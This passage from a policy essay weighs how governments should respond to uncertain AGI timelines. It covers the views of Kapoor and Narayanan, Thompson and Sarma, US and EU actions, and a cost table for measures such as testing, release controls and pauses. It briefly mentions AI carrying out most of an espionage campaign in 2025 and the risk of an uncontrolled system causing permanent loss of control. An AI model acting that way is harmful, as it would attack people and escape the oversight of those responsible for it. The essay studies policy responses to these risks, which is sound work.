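Other criticisms would hold even if AGI arrived next year. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. That is a judgement about what researchers should do, so benchmark results can't refute it. Salvaggio complains that labour unions have had little say in a project meant to transform work, and AI Now warns that AGI would concentrate power in the few companies that own the data and computing resources. Both concerns would become more urgent if AGI were built.

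The date when AGI might arrive also does not determine what governments owe people harmed by existing systems. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against heavy precaution does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. Someone could therefore oppose a ban on superintelligence and still want much stricter rules for existing systems.

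The evidence is mixed on whether attention to AGI caused governments to neglect these harms. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. In Washington, interest in bias collapsed under advisers who publicly denied that AGI was imminent, so belief in AGI cannot be the reason. The EU kept rules for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Politicians who want to ignore a present harm seem able to do so whether or not they have AGI as an excuse.

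### Wrong in both directions?

Governments can be too slow on some measures and too drastic on others. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asks whether AI is normal at all. He accepts that its economic effects have been ordinary so far, but thinks its dangers justify unusual government powers.

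Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because a hacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. They propose resilience instead: paying people to find software flaws, defending hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether or not an attack comes from AI, but they admit that governments have invested far too little in them.

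They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Trump's order of June 2026 ranks low on this scale because it gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The decision that month to make Anthropic cut off foreign users ranks much higher. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's framework as "de facto" licensing. The framework's text was still secret, so companies and allies were unsure which models it covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

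Updating too late may lead governments to overcorrect. A government that has not strengthened its hospitals' networks has few options when a model like Mythos appears, and restricting the model is the quickest. Yet restrictions may help for only a few months, because open models follow the best ones so closely. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have coped with "superhuman" tools before. Programs that anyone can download have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since those programs do not plan and carry out most of an espionage campaign, as AI did in 2025.

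On this view, earlier spending would have reduced the need for later compulsion. This is the most persuasive account of the American record, but it explains the EU less well. The EU spent years passing a law through ordinary procedures and then had too few staff to enforce it.

### New forecasts, old plans

Officials may also have changed what they expected without changing what they did. Von der Leyen said that AI would approach human reasoning within a year, while the Commission planned data centres for 2027 or 2028. The American security professionals surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2032 for AGI, and many complained that their institutions were not preparing for it.

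Sarma and colleagues suggest this is because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given decision would make it more or less likely. They recommend forecasts that depend on a choice, such as how the probability of a serious cyber-attack would change if a government tested models before release. Few such forecasts exist for AGI, partly because they are harder to make and score.

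Governments should not be expected to change every plan with every forecast. A testing institute, for example, is worth having whether the chance of AGI is 10% or 40%. But most governments had no public contingency plan for either probability, so this does little to excuse them.

The US government has also planned for advanced AI without endorsing a forecast that AGI is near. Congress ordered the Pentagon to analyse AGI without saying when it might arrive, and the Trump administration wrote rules for dangerous models after some of its officials had dismissed AGI as a distraction. US plans have followed incidents and political opportunities more closely than forecasts.

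### What each error costs

Two officials who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do. If both put the chance of AGI at 20%, one who thinks a measure would avert a loss 20 times its cost should act, while one who thinks the loss is only twice the cost should wait.

Part of that disagreement is factual. They may differ over how much damage an uncontrolled system could do, or whether the measure would prevent it. The rest is about values, such as how much growth to give up for safety, or how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a certain but smaller harm today. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that a government official and a venture capitalist can share a forecast but weigh security against innovation differently.

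| Measure | Cost if AGI is far off | Cost of going without if AGI is near | Main dispute over facts | Main dispute over values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and contingency plans | Staff and laboratories, which have other uses | Officials improvise without information | Few | Few |
| Resilience to cyber and biological attack | Public money, much of it well spent anyway | Attackers benefit before defenders | How well defences would hold | Who should pay |
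| Control over model releases | Lost uses, stronger incumbents, wider state power | Dangerous abilities spread | How long control would last | How much liberty to trade for safety |
| Pause or ban | Years of lost benefits | People may lose control permanently | How likely disaster is | What risk is acceptable |
| State race to build AGI | Wasted money and a needless rivalry | A rival may gain a decisive lead | Whether a lead would be decisive | Which danger matters more |

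The harms also differ in whether governments can undo them. An uncontrolled system or an engineered pandemic might cause permanent damage, which is the best reason to accept some false alarms. But emergency powers can last too. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that dynamite terrorism helped expand FBI surveillance, and that the US government once treated encryption software as an arms export. Courts and later administrations reversed the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Critics and supporters of restrictions often count only the lasting harms that support their own side.

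Sarma and colleagues propose that governments require different evidence for different decisions. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for signs of displacement in wages and employment before helping workers, as long as they have already built the means to deliver that help. This approach would have supported British testing in 2021, but not a pension plan that assumed AGI by 2030.

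People with very different forecasts can support many of the same policies. *Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity on the assumption that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect decades of gradual change, want early-warning systems and better coordination between agencies. They say that both camps also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and that in May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these measures. Because both camps support them, disagreement about when AGI will arrive cannot explain the delay.
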